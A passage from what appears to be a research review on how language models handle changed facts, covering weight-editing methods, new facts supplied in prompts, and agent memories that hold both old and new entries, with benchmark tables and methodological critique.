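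The models did have some success combining two invented facts that had appeared together in one training document or in the prompt, and combining an invented fact with one they had known since their original training. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked about the language's creator or year of release. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model got more than 99% of the new facts right, about 65% of the existing ones and about 20% of the two-hop questions. So it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both. A change of prime minister looks more like this experiment than the one with Russ and Hay, since the model usually already knows about the new officeholder.

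Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation of the pattern. They trained small models from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included two-hop questions that used 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only as single facts. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact came from the 95%, even if the first came from the 5%. When the second fact came from the 5%, the models failed throughout training. When a model is asked for a single fact, its early layers produce the answer, so its later layers learn only to pass that answer on. A two-hop question requires the later layers to look up the second fact, which they had not been trained to do for the 5%.

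If this holds for large models, a newly learned fact should be easier to use at the start of a chain than at the end. For example, if the new fact is who the prime minister is, "Where was the prime minister's spouse born?" starts from it, while "Who leads the country where this footballer was born?" ends at it. He and colleagues found results that fit this prediction. After a ROME edit at layer 5 of GPT-J, the model answered 28.3% of two-hop questions that began with the edited fact and 3.9% of those that ended with it. Zhang and colleagues largely removed the problem in their small models by passing the signal through the same layers twice, so that the second lookup could use the same layers as the first. Accuracy on the two failing kinds of question rose to 97% and 84%, and to 79% and 66% on sentences built from Wikidata. This method requires a model designed and trained this way, so it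 doesn't help update an existing one.

### Attempts to make edits spread

He and colleagues tried to fix the ordering problem by writing the same edit into six layers between the 5th and the 20th, so that a copy would be available wherever the model used it. Average two-hop accuracy on GPT-J rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. Accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8% on questions that use the edited fact in the second step, but fell from 28.3% to 23.3% on those that use it in the first.

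The edits had severe side effects. On a separate test, the share of facts about neighbouring subjects on which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and its text became much more repetitive. The model also sometimes gave the edited value as the answer to a question that only depended on it. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, and the question is which country the tallest building is in, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of the country. He and colleagues measured the share of otherwise correct answers that the edited value displaced in this way. It was 30% after one edit at layer 5 and 56% after six edits, compared with 3% in the unedited model.

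Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found that spreading an edit to related facts tends to come with damage to facts that should stay the same. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went wrong. The damage was worst where the facts to be kept were close together in the model's internal representation.

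Huang and colleagues' method plans each edit together with related facts. It chooses targets that let those facts change together, penalises changes that would disturb facts to be kept, and rejects an edit if the plan looks bad. On 839 RippleEdits edits to popular subjects, applied ten at a time to LLaMA3 8B, it answered 58.2% of questions that chain the edit with another fact correctly, compared with 37.3% for ROME and 43.2% for AlphaEdit. It kept 72.4% of unrelated facts about the subject intact, compared with 36.1% for ROME and 55.7% for AlphaEdit. However, all the editors had an advantage over those of 2023, because each was given a set of related facts to write in alongside the main edit. Part of the apparent spread therefore comes from writing in those facts directly.

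*PropMEND* (2025), like MEND, uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs changes to another network's weights. It trains the hypernetwork to make edits whose consequences the model can work out, and aims for this to be a general skill. On dependent questions in a controlled version of RippleEdits, Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.3% unedited, 38.1% with the new fact placed before the question, and 76.7% with *PropMEND*. But those questions involved the same kinds of entities and relations as the hypernetwork's training. *PropMEND* scored 35.2% with unfamiliar entities and 18.3% with unfamiliar entities and relations, below the 31.7% from placing the fact before the question. The hypernetwork had mostly learned how particular kinds of fact spread, which limits its use for changes that nobody anticipated.

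Other methods change the training data. *CaKE* (2025) trains the model on examples designed to make it pass the new fact through the internal pathway it uses for multi-step questions. The training examples had only two hops, but *CaKE* also improved results on longer chains, and it helped wherever the edited fact appeared in the chain. In one example, which made the baseball player Eddie Mathews a citizen of the United Kingdom, the bridge appeared much more strongly inside the model after an edit with *CaKE* than after one with MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

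The largest gains came from Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes a short background story around the new fact, for example that the fictitious Robert Sterling has become chief executive of McDonald's.
2. The model that is to learn the fact writes questions that cannot be answered without it, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
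3. A copy of the model that can read the story answers the questions, and the original learns to produce the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on MQuAKE's invented edits after removing questions that the model couldn't answer even before the edit, which removes the compositionality gap from the comparison. They also built a more realistic set of edits, in which officials, chief executives and headquarters change and the new people are fictional. The table gives the percentage of dependent questions the model answered correctly, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

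| Method | Invented edits, immediate | Invented edits, after reasoning | Realistic edits, immediate | Realistic edits, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 11.7 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.6 | 14.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 23.7 | 27.1 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| Copying a story-reading model, direct questions | 36.0 | 41.8 | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| Copying a story-reading model, multi-hop questions, answers only | 89.0 | 43.6 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
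| Copying a story-reading model, multi-hop questions, with its reasoning | not tested | 83.0 | not tested | 89.8 |

ROME scored 7.4% on GPT-J in 2023 and later scored 11.7% on a model five times the size, with an easier selection of questions. So the editors that change a few matrices have hardly improved on this test. Ordinary fine-tuning did far better on realistic edits than on invented ones. Most of the failures that made weight updates look hopeless seem to come from how the older editors store a fact and from the strangeness of the facts.

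Written reasoning did not fix the older editing methods' failures, and it even made the edited models less likely to state the new fact. When asked directly about a realistic edit, the AlphaEdit model gave the new fact 96.5% of the time if it answered immediately and 17.5% of the time if it reasoned first. This matters because current models usually reason before they answer. Reasoning let a model combine the facts it had learned through fine-tuning in Balesni and colleagues' work, but after a ROME or AlphaEdit edit, it gives the model more opportunity to arrive at the old value.

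There is also some evidence that missed updates compound. Gao and colleagues wrote questions that need two or three new facts at once, and the fine-tuned model's immediate accuracy fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. If each new fact independently had an 86.5% chance of working, accuracy would have been between 65% and 75%, though these questions may be harder in other ways. The full method, with answers only, scored 71.9% on them immediately and 99.0% after reasoning, so the extra loss is avoidable. Splitting the updates into five successive batches lowered accuracy on earlier batches only modestly. Gao and colleagues also found that the edited models occasionally applied a new fact where it did not belong.

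### Edited models and models in use

Many of the edits in these tests would never appear in a real update. Gao and colleagues cite one that makes Swedish the official language of Japan. A model that rejects this is behaving sensibly, but the test still records a missed update. In one example, Qwen3 recalled an edit stating that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, called it fictional in its reasoning, and reverted to what it had learned before. The story format reduced this problem. When Gao and colleagues trained on bare statements instead, the teacher model that supplied the answers sometimes wrote that the new fact contradicted the real world but that it would go along with it anyway, and the student model learned to treat the fact as a temporary premise. Low scores on invented edits are therefore poor evidence about how a model would handle a real change of prime minister.

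Reports of real changes also contain much more related information. After Burnham took office, newspapers published articles that named him, his wife and his party together. A developer who trains a new model on those articles teaches it many of the dependent facts directly, and Balesni and colleagues found that the facts a model can combine are those that appear in the same document. A model is most likely to miss consequences that few people write down, such as the effect of an obscure change in a software library on code that uses it indirectly.

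The models are small or old by current standards. Most of the scores come from GPT-J, a 2021 model, or from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest open model in these experiments has 70 billion. Size helps to some degree. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's average score on RippleEdits rose with model size, and Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap between immediate and written-out two-hop answers may shrink in larger models. Yet GPT-4o showed the two-hop curse on invented facts as completely as Llama 3 8B did. A stronger model can also lose more correct answers to a missed update, because with the right fact it would have answered more of the dependent questions correctly.

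Developers rarely write single facts into a deployed model, since they can release a newer model or rely on search instead. The editing results apply most directly to companies that fine-tune a model on their own changing records. For those companies, the results support testing the questions that depend on an update as well as the update itself.

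## Experiments that state the new fact in the prompt

When a prompt states a new fact, the old one remains in the model's weights, so the model could answer with either. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) reviews earlier work on this conflict. In 2021, question-answering models tended to repeat memorised answers when a passage contradicted them. Later language models followed a coherent passage that contradicted their memorised answer, but often gave the memorised answer if the prompt contained evidence for both.

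Much of that work tested models only on the contradicted fact. TRACK, the benchmark that Feng and colleagues presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, tests them on questions whose answers depend on that fact.

### How TRACK works

TRACK has 500 questions in each of three domains. The Wikipedia questions are chains of two to six facts, drawn from Wikidata in September 2025. The code questions come from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems, and the mathematics questions from PRM800K, a set of problems with worked solutions. Each model goes through four steps:

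1. Software splits the question into the separate facts needed to answer it, about four on average (five in mathematics).
2. The model answers a direct question about each fact ten times. If the right answer isn't the most common one, the fact counts as unknown.
3. The model answers the full question twice, once with nothing added and once with its own unknown facts listed after the question.
4. A second model, GPT-5-mini, marks the final answer and the written reasoning separately.

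This produces three scores. Answer pass is the share of questions with a correct final answer. Full knowledge entailment is the share in which the reasoning supports every fact the question needs, including those the model already knew. Holistic pass is the share that meets both conditions. A response with a masked error counts toward answer pass but not toward the other two.

Feng and colleagues also vary how many other facts are in the prompt. Their "knowledge aggregation scope" is the number of questions whose missing facts go into one list. At a scope of 1, the model sees only the missing facts for the question it is answering. At 500, it sees every fact it lacks for the whole domain and must find the few it needs.

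Two design choices limit what TRACK can show about missed updates. First, a fact the model doesn't know isn't necessarily one that has changed. The Wikipedia chains include facts that never change, such as who wrote a book or where somebody died, so many supplied facts add missing information instead of replacing an old value. Mathematics doesn't go out of date, and the supplied "facts" there include intermediate results from the worked solution. Second, the prompt tells the model to update its knowledge if the supplied facts conflict with it, and shows an example of a model doing so. Users who paste in a news article rarely include such an instruction or example.

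### Large gains on Wikipedia questions, small ones elsewhere

The table gives the holistic pass on Wikipedia questions, in percent.

| Model | No facts | Scope 1 | Scope 10 | Scope 100 | Scope 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 7.7 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
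| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 14.2 |

Qwen-3 1.7B improved greatly when given the facts it lacked, but lost most of the gain when those facts were mixed with the missing facts for 499 other questions. GPT-4.1-mini stayed near 71% throughout, and o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, stayed between 78% and 80%.

The Qwen decline seems to come from trouble finding the needed facts in the list. The 500 questions need about 2,000 facts of a dozen tokens each, so the longest list is at most 25,000 tokens, and even with that list Qwen-3 1.7B did much better than with no facts. The comparison also slightly favors GPT-4.1-mini, because each model's list holds only the facts it lacks, and GPT-4.1-mini lacked at least one fact on 363 questions, compared with 498 for Qwen-3 1.7B.

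Llama-3.2 11B's share of correct answers rose only from 32.6% to 34.0% when the prompt listed the missing facts, although the list contains the answer itself whenever the last fact in the chain is missing. A Qwen model a sixth of its size got 90.9% right with the same kind of list. Since the whole Llama family gained almost nothing from the supplied facts, I suspect the prompt format at least as much as the models' tendency to keep using the old values, but the experiment can't separate the two.

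TRACK also allows a rough estimate of transmission. The next table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct, using only questions where the model lacked at least one fact. Each cell gives the score without the facts in the prompt, then with them.

| Model | Wikipedia | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 17 → 91 | 24 → 25 | 56 → 54 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 23 → 94 | 34 → 34 | 67 → 67 |
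| Qwen-3 8B | 21 → 92 | 39 → 39 | 78 → 82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35 → 95 | 51 → 52 | 90 → 99 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 25 → 27 | 28 → 24 | 33 → 34 |

On Wikipedia questions, GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was about 60 percentage points higher without the facts, and the Qwen models' error rates were 70 to 74 points higher. The models lacked several facts at once on these questions, so the figures probably overstate the effect of a single stale fact. Without the facts, GPT-4.1-mini still answered 35% of the questions correctly, which gives a rough idea of how often a model can be right despite missing facts. It both answered correctly and supported every fact in only 7.3% of cases, so most of those correct answers came from masking, guessing or steps it left out of its reasoning.

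The code problems already tell the model which functions to use, which may be why a list of those functions adds so little. Most of the remaining errors are in the rest of the program. o4-mini used every required function properly in 77.0% of its programs, but only 40.6% also worked, as judged by GPT-5-mini, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. These are reasoning errors and don't count as missed updates. Supplying the information made a large difference only for GPT-4.1-mini in mathematics, where the supplied steps removed nearly all of its errors.

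### First failures and later ones

TRACK tests spreading errors most directly by checking whether a model's reasoning supports each required fact after the model has received the facts it was missing. The first required fact that the reasoning fails to support counts as a direct failure, and every fact missed after that counts as error propagation. Averaged over all the models, direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of facts, depending on the domain, and error propagation made up 7.6% to 32.2%. Feng and colleagues found propagation most severe on Wikipedia questions. They describe a compounding effect in which "a single mistake derails the entire reasoning process".

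The data don't establish that one miss causes another, because the labels depend only on order. The first miss in a question is labeled a direct failure, and any later miss is labeled error propagation. Suppose a question needs four facts and a model misses each one independently 40% of the time. No miss causes any other, yet 22% of all facts would be labeled direct failures and 18% error propagation.

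Misses that cluster for other reasons inflate the second figure further. If a model ignores the supplied list, as the Llama models included in the averages nearly did, a question with four unknown facts can produce one direct failure and three propagated ones. A terse reply can have the same effect, since the judge fails any fact that the reasoning doesn't mention, even if the final answer is right.

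Some of the later failures must be real consequences of the first. In a Wikipedia chain, a model that starts from Sunak can't support the facts about Starmer's wife. In code, the facts are often separate function calls, and misusing one gives a model little reason to misuse the next. So the propagation label is most believable on Wikipedia, where the figure is also highest. To find out how much of the measured propagation is causal, an experimenter would have to supply the right value at the first failure and count how many later failures disappear.

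*M-TRACE* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues) describes a similar pattern with dates, which it calls time-anchor drift. The model settles on a wrong point in time early in its reasoning and carries that error into later steps.

### Can a correct fact make answers worse?

Feng and colleagues report that giving a model updated facts "can worsen performance" compared with giving it none. Their confidence intervals don't support this for the simplest method, which just lists the facts after the question. Across seven models and three domains, the holistic pass at scope 1 fell in five of 21 comparisons, by at most 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily in all five.

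Other ways of delivering the facts did cause clear losses. MeLLo, a step-by-step method from Zhong and colleagues, cut Llama-3.2 11B's correct answers on Wikipedia from 32.6% to 22.0% and Qwen-3 8B's holistic pass rate in mathematics from 68.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning Qwen-3 4B on the missing facts from all 500 questions in a domain reduced its holistic pass rate to zero on both Wikipedia and code. The procedures themselves are the most likely cause, since MeLLo imposes its own breakdown of the problem and the fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model.

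The results for models that think at length are harder to interpret. With the facts supplied and thinking switched on, Qwen-3 1.7B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. Its holistic pass rate fell from 48.3% to 7.1%, because the judge found support for every required fact in only 19.3% of its responses. Those figures imply that the model answered correctly in 37% of the responses the judge counted as faithful and in 85% of the others.

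If faithful reasoning goes with wrong answers, the faithfulness score probably measures something else, such as how much of the reasoning appears in the text the judge reads. If the judge saw only the reply after the thinking, a short correct reply would fail. Feng and colleagues also capped each response at 8,192 tokens, which a long chain of thought can use up before it reaches an answer.

The comparison also lacks a run with thinking but without facts. The baseline has neither, so the comparison can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of the facts. At a scope of 500, Qwen-3 8B with thinking scored 11.2% on Wikipedia questions, about the same as the 10.3% it scored without facts. That could be a real collapse, but the results for larger scopes give only the holistic pass, so they don't show whether the answers collapsed too.

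### Facts that changed after training

Several tests from 2026 draw their updates only from facts that really changed. *WikiRecentChanges*, by Wallat and colleagues, has about 2,400 Wikidata facts that changed during 2025 and 2,381 that stayed the same, with supporting passages written by a Qwen model. The stable facts show whether a method that makes a model adopt new values also changes its answers about facts that should stay the same. According to Phan and Nguyen, telling the models the current date and their own training cutoff brought mostly small gains. This is unsurprising if the weights lack the new value, since a date can only help a model recall a value it has already learned.

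Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, went further and supplied the page that contained the change. They collected 225 facts, from football transfers to drug labels, that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest stated cutoff among the models they tested. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, answered 23.3% of open questions correctly without search, which suggests how much a model can infer or guess. In one run with search, it searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over.

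To see whether the trouble lay in finding the fact or in using it, Walters and colleagues gave three open models 50 out-of-date claims about sport. In one condition the models had to find the right page in a list of search results, and in the other the page was already in the prompt. The number of outdated claims endorsed fell as follows:

| Model | Model must find the page | Page in the prompt |
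|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

gemma-4-31b had opened no page in any of its 14 failures, so it had probably never received the new fact. About half of qwen3-8b's errors remained even with the current page in its context, so in those cases it failed to apply the change. The test asked direct questions about the changed fact and doesn't measure whether the errors carry over into answers that depend on it.

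Phan and Nguyen based their test on one event with very high severity. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. This changed most addresses in the country, and the places it did not change serve as controls. A model that knows, for example, that Binh Duong province became part of Ho Chi Minh City should be able to work out the new province of an address in Binh Duong.

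At least 20 of the 67 models knew about the reform. When asked about an old address with no date given, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding only a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. These models knew the new province but answered with the old one by default. Some of these answers are defensible, because an address in the old form suggests that the user has the old map in mind, but a user who wants to post a parcel today gets no warning of the change.

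The position of the date seems to matter too. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of addresses. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Because these two setups differ in both reasoning and date placement, comparing them can't isolate the effect of placement. Phan and Nguyen also ran these comparisons after seeing their main results, on 80 addresses with one run each.

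Models also prefer older values in facts about who holds an office, though less often. Phan and Nguyen describe work by Hossain and colleagues in which four open base models rated the previous officeholder above the current one in 4% to 10% of the cases where they could still recover the current one. Adding a one-line date corrected 61% to 81% of those cases.

### Telling the model which source to trust

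TRACK's prompt tells models to prefer the supplied facts. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured the effect of such an instruction. It paired 3,629 questions about news events with a true passage and a false one, and compared two prompts. The baseline prompt tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and to give the answer it believes. The "Verify" prompt tells it to check whether the passage is reliable, then answer from the passage or decline to answer.

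For events before its training cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time under the baseline prompt and 74.8% under Verify. Verify also lowered its accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer. For events after the cutoff, which GPT-5.1 knew little about, it adopted the false answer 92.0% of the time under the baseline prompt and answered correctly from a true passage 86.9% of the time. A model with no stored knowledge of a subject apparently accepts a false update about as readily as a true one.

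For older events, the weights often contain an answer, and GPT-5.1 resisted more than half of the false passages. This is good behaviour when the passage is false, but when a fact has genuinely changed, the conflict is much the same, with a confident answer in the weights and a passage that contradicts it. Resisting the passage would then produce a missed update. FutureBench can't show how often this would happen, because any passage in it that contradicts an answer the model got right on its own is false.

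Lai and Huang also tried a prompt in which they warned the model about misleading passages and told it to prioritize its own knowledge. On the older events, this restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the answers that Verify had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. I expect the same prompt to do harm when a fact has changed, since it favours the old value.

### Dependent questions on newer models

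In *MIRAGE*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,100 questions that each require two to four facts. For 2,639 of them, a language model altered a fact in the middle of a chain that the tested model could otherwise complete, and the tested model could retrieve the new value. The most common failure was that the tested model answered the altered step from its weights. When a step's answer doesn't fit its subquestion, their method has the model estimate the chance that its own answer is true. The model keeps that answer if the chance is at least 50% and otherwise answers from the retrieved text. On questions with one change, GPT-4o scored 73.7% with this method and 52.2% with an earlier one.

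The rule is odd for updates because a model that is confident of an outdated fact would keep it. The gain may come from other parts of the method, which also repairs chains that loop or break off. The changes are invented, so it is hard to say what would happen with real ones.

*Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold* (2026) compiles scores from another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, whose prompts are long lists of facts in which later entries replace earlier ones. The scores are percentages of correct answers, given separately for questions that require only looking up a fact and those that require several steps of reasoning from the facts.

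| Model | Length of list (tokens) | Direct question | Dependent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6,000 | 92 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 262,000 | 60 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 6,000 | 100 | 80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 262,000 | 78 | 28 |

If GPT-4o looked up each fact with 92% accuracy and made no mistakes combining them, it would get a four-fact chain right 72% of the time. It got 28%, so most of the loss came from something other than lookup errors. Reasoning recovered much of this loss on the short list. On the long list, GPT-5-mini still scored below the 37% expected from four independent lookups at 78% accuracy each.

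*When Context Changes* (2026) tests far longer chains than any of these. Its prompts contain logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations, many of which move items between 16 slots, so that each move starts from the result of earlier ones. The model must say what one slot holds at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly for 12 of 17 logs, and for all 17 when the prompt gave a snapshot of the state instead. It got 16 of 17 right on a control version that set out the history in linear form, but the difference between 12 and 16 could be due to chance (p = 0.22).

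If one slip is enough to make the answer wrong, 12 out of 17 corresponds to about one slip in 6,000 operations. At that rate, almost any test of single updates would show no errors, and they only become visible here because each result feeds the next. The parcels are invented, so the model has no stored facts about them that conflict with the updates, and the failures come from keeping track of many changes. A log about real offices or companies would add interference from old values the model learned in training.

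## Experiments on agents that hold both the old fact and the new one in memory

An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools, often needs facts from earlier sessions. Its memory usually holds far more entries than the software copies into the context for any one question. The software usually chooses these entries by similarity search. A separate model converts the question and every entry into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software returns the entries closest to the question.

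Similarity search ignores time. Suppose the store holds "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later date, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A question about Sagan's current team names Sagan but neither team, so it is about equally close to both entries. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* with Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. Similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of 468 questions.

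Deleting the old entry when a new one arrives would solve the problem, but the software must first recognise that the two describe the same fact. When every entry gave a person's full name, simple name matching put the current value first for 97.2% of questions. When later entries used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the share fell to 16.9%. A matcher with a full list of short forms reached 77.6%, about five points below perfect matching.

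Published memory systems have trouble with this too. On a sample of 150 facts, Graphiti correctly marked most outdated entries as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and put the current value first only 34.7% of the time. Using the marks in the search raised that to 83.3%. ERASE, which edits stored entries whenever a new one arrives, sometimes deleted facts that the new entry had not mentioned. When Qwen2.5-14B made the editing decisions, retrieval returned no version of 13.3% of the facts.

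### Which entry the model follows

Models can answer incorrectly even when they retrieve the current entry, if they also retrieve older versions. Murshed compared two methods that put the same entry first for every question, nearly always the current one. One method had removed the older versions from the store, and the other had left them in, so they filled some of the remaining four places. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7% with them, while GLM-4.6 answered 97.9% and 68.4% correctly. When each entry showed its year, both methods scored 98.3% with Qwen and were within two percentage points of each other with GLM.

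Old entries also cause more errors than irrelevant ones. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% and 87.8%, and every wrong answer was the old value. But the updates were invented, and the old values were often true. For example, one update changed the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. The models' weights therefore supported the old value as well, and Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this influence from that of the outdated statement. Murshed's result is less vulnerable to this problem, because Qwen2.5-14B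 could answer only 8.8% of the questions in that experiment without any entries.

The questions came from MemoryAgentBench. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold* identifies 67 of the benchmark's harder questions whose official answers rely on statements that later ones had replaced. For example, one official answer is New Delhi even though an update had made Grosseto the capital of India. A third of the multi-step questions on the longest list have this problem. A model that followed the newest statements would be marked wrong on those questions, so if it made four independent lookups at 78% accuracy each, it should score about 25% on that list instead of 37%. GPT-5-mini's 28% on dependent questions there is therefore not evidence that it has extra trouble combining facts.

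### Notes that look newer than they are

If dates help a model choose between an old fact and a new one, a wrong date should mislead it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested this on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, the prompt contains a correct calendar entry that puts a meeting in Room B and an old stored note that puts it in Room A. When the old note was left plain, the 0.6B model followed it 19% of the time and the three larger models almost never did. When the experimenters made the note look as current as they could, the 0.6B model followed it 63% of the time and the 8B model followed it every time.

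Hu and Ramachandran varied four features of the note independently to find out which ones mattered, which gave 16 combinations for each of 150 scenarios. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the share of answers that followed the old note, averaged over the settings of the other three.

| Change to the old note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the label that identifies it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
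| Date it later than the current entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Attribute it to an official source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Place it before the current entry | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A date one day later was enough to produce the date effect, and longer gaps added little. Restoring the label removed the effect. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters also showed the date effect, at 53 and 41 points, but they did not show the smallest Qwen model's preference for the entry placed first.

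The larger models' mistake is reasonable. If a calendar entry from 3 March says Room B and an unlabelled entry from 4 March says Room A, the meeting has probably moved, and a good assistant would choose Room A or ask. The larger models also read dates more accurately in a separate test, so part of the apparent increase in vulnerability with size comes from better use of dates. The result matters for missed updates because software can put a new date on an old fact. An assistant that summarises last year's project file today might save "prime minister: Keir Starmer" under today's date, and a model that relies on dates would then choose it over a correct entry from August. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

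Hu and Ramachandran also report that all four models followed a stale note 92% to 100% of the time when the prompt contained no other source for the fact. They call this over-trust, but following the only available information is reasonable if most notes are right, and nothing in these prompts indicated that the note was wrong. Their finding that a thinking mode doesn't help comes from the same scenarios, so it doesn't show whether thinking helps when the prompt also contains the current value.

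When Hu and Ramachandran labeled both entries with their true source and date, accuracy on the conflicting prompts rose from 37% to 90% for the 4B model and from 41% to 95% for the 8B model. The two smaller models reached 79% and 72%. Removing the old entry brought all four to at least 95%.

### Changes that nobody announces

In the tests so far, the new entry states the new value, but people often mention a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user says something early on and, days to years later, says something else that implies the first statement is no longer true, without mentioning it. Each scenario hides the two conversations among 48 unrelated ones, about 150,000 tokens in all. Language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed and edited them.

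Half of the conflicts are Type I, in which the same attribute changes. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. The others are Type II, in which a change in one attribute invalidates another. For instance, a user who cycles to work every day later asks how to recover from a broken leg, and the assistant should stop assuming that they commute by bicycle. Type II is closer to a downstream error because the user's later message doesn't mention the fact that needs correcting.

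Three probes follow each scenario, in separate calls to the model. For the cyclist they are:

- State resolution asks directly about the old fact: does the user still commute by bike?
- Premise resistance presupposes the old fact: since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- Implicit policy adaptation is an ordinary request that depends on the new fact and mentions neither: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

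Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marks the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The row for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that run on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Asked directly: Type I | Asked directly: Type II | Old fact presupposed: Type I | Old fact presupposed: Type II | Ordinary request: Type I | Ordinary request: Type II | Overall |
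|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
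| CUPMEM | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

The best model tested without a memory system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. On Type I conflicts, it recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but rejected the old fact only 30% of the time when a question presupposed it. The difference means that in at least 62% of these scenarios, it recognised the change but still accepted the outdated premise. By the same calculation, it recognised the change but failed to apply it to ordinary requests in at least 21% of Type I scenarios and at least 14% of Type II scenarios.

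The models in this table date from early 2026 or before, and later models were tested in different set-ups. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 5,700 tokens of retrieved excerpts instead of the full history, and it scored 38% to 40% depending on the judge. The excerpts contained both the old and the new statement only 58% of the time, so some of the failures came from the search step. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the Type II scenarios into a task in which an agent rejoins a team after four colleagues have changed the shared state. With the best existing method for each model, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5-122B 30.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 26.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a heavier model than Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 46% on the original Type II probes, so the set-up seems to matter as much as the model.

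Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* introduces another memory benchmark, Memora. It mentions spot checks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and describes the results across all the systems tested as "humbling".

### What counts as a failure in STALE

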